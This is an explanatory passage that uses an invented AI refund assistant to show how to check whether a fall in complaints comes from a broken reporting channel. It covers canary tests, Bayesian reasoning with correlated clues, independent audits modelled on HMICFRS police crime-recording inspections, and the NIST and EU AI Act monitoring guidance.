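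The complaint database sent its heartbeat signal every five minutes all month. This rules out a long database outage, but the signal doesn't pass through the app's complaint form. If the company had sent a test complaint (a canary) through the app each day, it would have found the fault on the ninth day.

The managers can test both entries in the log by splitting the data. Refund complaints and other complaints both fell by 40%, so the correction to the refund answers can't explain the whole fall. The app accounts for 36 of the 40 missing complaints, and no complaints came through it after the eighth day.

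The managers then send ten test complaints by each route. All the website and phone complaints arrive, but none from the app do. They can now estimate what the count would have been with a working form. The app produced 14 complaints in eight days, or about 52 in 30 days. Adding 37 from the website and 9 by phone gives about 99, almost the same as the first month. Because 14 is a small number, the plausible range for the total is wide, from about 75 to 134.

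The managers now know why the count fell. If they only want a count they can trust, they can repair the form and stop here. If they want to expand the assistant because it has become safer, they also need the random sample, since none of the first five checks measures harm. They would need the sample even if every test complaint had arrived, because customers might be giving up on the form or failing to notice errors.

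The company can change the order of these steps. If the assistant gave medical advice, one person should send test complaints within the hour while another reads the change log.

### How sure can the managers be that the channel is broken?

The evidence is often less clear than a form that loses every complaint. Suppose the company records how severe each complaint is but not how it arrived, and that some test complaints go missing for no obvious reason. *Bayes' rule* shows how to combine such clues:

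**odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence**

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the evidence is if the channel is broken than if it works. All the inputs here are invented:

1. Before looking at the evidence, the managers put the odds of a broken channel at 1 to 3, or 25%, because about a quarter of earlier sharp falls came from faults.
2. The share of severe complaints rose from 20% to 30%. They expect a shift like this in 45% of months with a broken channel and 15% of months with a working one, which is a ratio of 3. The odds become 1 to 1.
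3. The seeded test fails. They expect this with 80% of broken channels and 4% of working ones, a ratio of 20. The odds become 20 to 1, or about 95%.

The ratio for the test is only 20 because a test can fail even when the channel works. For example, the test program might fail to find a button that has since moved in the app. A staff member could check this by trying to submit a complaint from an ordinary phone.

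A passed test would have been weaker evidence than a failed one. Since 20% of broken channels and 96% of working ones would pass, the odds that the channel was broken would have been about 1 to 5, or 17%. A broken channel can pass because some faults, such as a tedious form, affect only real customers.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Managers who began at 1 to 10 would end at 6 to 1, or 86%. People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree that the evidence multiplies them by 60.

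### Clues that come from the same cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent once we know whether the channel works. Clues that share a cause usually make the answer look more certain than it is. Suppose the managers discover that the missing complaints came from the app, and judge this ten times more likely if the channel is broken. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 200 to 1. But the loss of app complaints may have caused the severity shift, in which case the shift adds almost no evidence. Leaving out the ratio for the severity shift gives odds of about 67 to 1.

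An innocent cause can also produce two clues at once. Suppose one software release corrects many of the assistant's small mistakes and moves the app's report button. Minor complaints fall because the assistant is better, and the test fails because the program can't find the button, although customers can. Among working channels with a severity shift, the test might then fail 16% of the time instead of 4%. The test's ratio would drop from 20 to 5, and the final odds from 20:1 to 5:1.

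For each new clue, the managers should ask how much more likely it is if the channel is broken than if harm has fallen, given everything they already know. If they can't estimate this, they can keep only the strongest clue from each group of clues that might share a cause. The failed test alone gives odds of about 7 to 1 that the channel is broken.

### What if the assistant also improved?

Harm may have fallen even if the channel is broken, so the 20 to 1 odds of a broken channel are not the odds that harm stayed the same. The managers can split the initial 25% chance of a broken channel into two cases, one in which harm also fell and one in which it stayed the same. If we assume the evidence is equally likely in both cases, it multiplies the odds of each against a working channel by 60.

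| Invented explanation | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant improved | 75% | 5% |
| Only the channel broke | 15% | 57% |
| Both | 10% | 38% |

The probability that the assistant improved falls from 85% to 43%. The managers can be nearly certain that they have a fault to repair and still have little idea whether the assistant is safer.

At this point, estimating the size of each effect is more useful than choosing between them. Suppose the managers send 60 test complaints, spread across the routes in the same proportions as real ones, and 48 arrive. Dividing the 60 real complaints by 0.8 gives 75, so the channel lost a fifth of complaints and harm fell by about a quarter. The uncertainty from running only 60 tests gives a range of roughly 68 to 88 complaints. The estimate also assumes that customers notice and report the same share of errors as before.

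### What to do in the meantime

Until they know more, the managers should say that complaints fell and that they are checking why, without calling the drop an improvement. They should postpone the expansion and keep the reviewers where they are. If the harm rate hasn't changed, doubling the assistant's use would add 2,000 harmful events a month. A few weeks' delay is a small loss by comparison, unless the assistant replaces something that does more harm.

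They should also mark the break on every chart that shows the complaint count. The line should stop at the ninth day of the second month and restart when the form works again. They should keep the original count of 60 in the record, beside the corrected estimate and its range, so that anyone can redo the correction later.

*How effectively do the police record crime?*, a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, shows how easily such a warning gets lost. It estimates the share of reported crimes that police record. In May 2023 the government changed the rules so that when a victim reports stalking or harassment together with another crime by the same person, forces record only one crime. This made forces appear better at recording violent crime. The report says that violent-crime figures from 2023 onwards can't be compared directly with earlier ones, but its summary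 reports an improvement of 26.7 percentage points since 2014 without repeating the warning. Many readers see only the summary, so the warning should appear next to the number.

The company should then try to recover the lost complaints, which probably include about 38 that reviewers would have accepted. The app's server may have kept failed submissions, and the company can invite everyone who opened the form after the ninth day to write again. Staff should file each recovered complaint under the date of the conversation it concerns.

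These complaints matter beyond the statistics because some of the customers are owed money. HMICFRS found that when police forces failed to record a crime, they were also less likely to investigate it properly, and too many victims missed out on protection and support.

Finally, the managers should send the correction to everyone who relied on the figure of 60, such as the board, the model's supplier and the team that planned the expansion. Someone who copied the old number into a presentation may not see the corrected dashboard.

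### Who should run the checks?

A team that earns bonuses for low complaint counts has a reason not to look for missing complaints. Even an honest team may stop at the first comforting explanation, and in this case the correction to the refund answers would have been one.

HMICFRS began its inspections of English and Welsh police forces in 2014 because of a similar concern that performance targets were affecting how forces recorded crime. For the 2021–25 round, all 43 forces handed over three months of records of calls and online reports. Inspectors drew a random sample of 19,414 records, listened to the calls, and checked whether the police had recorded the crimes people described.

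| Inspections | All crimes recorded | Violent crimes recorded | Sexual offences recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The 2014 estimate for all crimes has a margin of two percentage points either way and excludes fraud, according to *What we found*, by the UK's statistics regulator, OSR. Taken at face value, the change for violent crime would raise the number of recorded violent crimes by 40% even if the number reported to the police stayed the same. This is the reverse of the invented case. Without the audits, nobody could say how much of a rise in recorded violence came from better recording.

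The inspections probably helped improve recording. HMICFRS rated four forces inadequate in the latest round, and all four had improved when it checked again. But every force faced inspection, so there is no comparison group, and HMICFRS also credits changes to the rules and national programmes. Another outside body, OSR (2024), reached a similar view of the trend after reviewing nine forces. It had more confidence in the data but warned that the nine might not represent the rest.

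Pressure to record more can also cause over-recording. Of the 16,257 recorded crimes in the inspectors' sample, 379 (2.3%) should not have been recorded, often in forces that were trying hard to improve. A deployer that rewarded its staff for high complaint counts would risk the same problem. It would do better to reward them for matching an outside checker's verdicts, whether the checker accepts or rejects a complaint.

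The inspectors also looked at incidents that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour against a person. Forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in that group, far below their overall rate. Cases closed under a label that keeps them out of the count are a good place to look for missing reports, so the invented company's auditor should read a sample of complaints that reviewers closed as "customer misunderstood the policy".

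These audits start when somebody contacts the police, so they can't find crimes that nobody reported. A similar audit of the invented company would cover the received and counted stages of its channel but would miss customers who never noticed an error or never complained.

The company could also divide the work between insiders and outsiders, as the police inspections did. In the earlier round, each force first listed the ways people reported crime to it and surveyed its staff about the culture around recording, according to HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity programme (crime recording inspections)*. Outside inspectors then audited the records. Insiders know about obscure channels, such as an old email address that still receives complaints, and outside auditors have no reason to leave them out of the sample.

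At the invented company, someone from internal audit or another department could choose the sample, send the test complaints and report directly to the board. The assistant's team should explain what each change did, but it shouldn't know when the tests will arrive or decide when the inquiry is over. A small company without an audit department could pay an outsider for a few days' work.

### Does any guidance require a test of the channel?

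Three of the main documents on monitoring AI after release, from NIST and the EU, do not require anyone to test whether a reporting channel works.

NIST's report, NIST AI 800-4, collects problems that practitioners raised at three workshops in 2025, along with problems found in 87 papers, but sets no requirements. Several of these problems would hamper the managers' investigation. Participants complained that there were no standards to monitor against and that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. They also saw few incentives to report incidents, and one asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks. Rao and colleagues list the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. They discuss the weaknesses of user feedback, such as pop-up surveys that only unhappy people answer, but not how to check whether complaints arrive.

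The EU AI Act requires more, but only for high-risk systems. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This data may come from deployers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, tell the provider about risks, and keep automatic logs for at least six months.

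A regulator could argue that a provider isn't collecting data systematically if it never checks whether complaints reach it. That seems a fair reading, but the text doesn't explicitly require such checks, and a company could plausibly claim to comply with a complaint form it has never tested. A provider could partly fix this itself by requiring regular test complaints in its instructions, which deployers would then have to follow.

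None of this will apply to the invented company's refund assistant. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to national governments, the European Commission gave customer-service chatbots as an example of systems that are not high-risk. It also explained that duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect until the rules for classifying high-risk systems apply, because no system counts as high-risk before then.

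The third document is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act's rules for the most capable models. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code lists user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms as examples of monitoring methods. Companies must consider these examples but need not adopt all of them. They must also tell users and other outsiders about direct reporting channels, "if available".

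The code's section on company culture comes closest to a test of whether reporting channels work. It suggests that one sign of a healthy culture is anonymous surveys showing that staff know the channels for raising concerns. Another is that staff actively use internal channels and the company acts on their reports. Both indicators are optional and concern employees, so a company could meet them while its public complaint form was broken. Active use is also as ambiguous as any other count of reports.

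The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more specific about independence. Larger companies can satisfy it by making a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk. Smaller companies need only name a senior executive for the task. Separating monitoring from research and product development would also suit the invented company, although the code doesn't apply to it.

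The EU can still add a channel test to its guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, which the Commission must publish, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include fields for when the provider last sent a test report through every public channel, how many arrived, and who checked. As of summer 2026, the Commission had also not published its final guidance on reporting serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.
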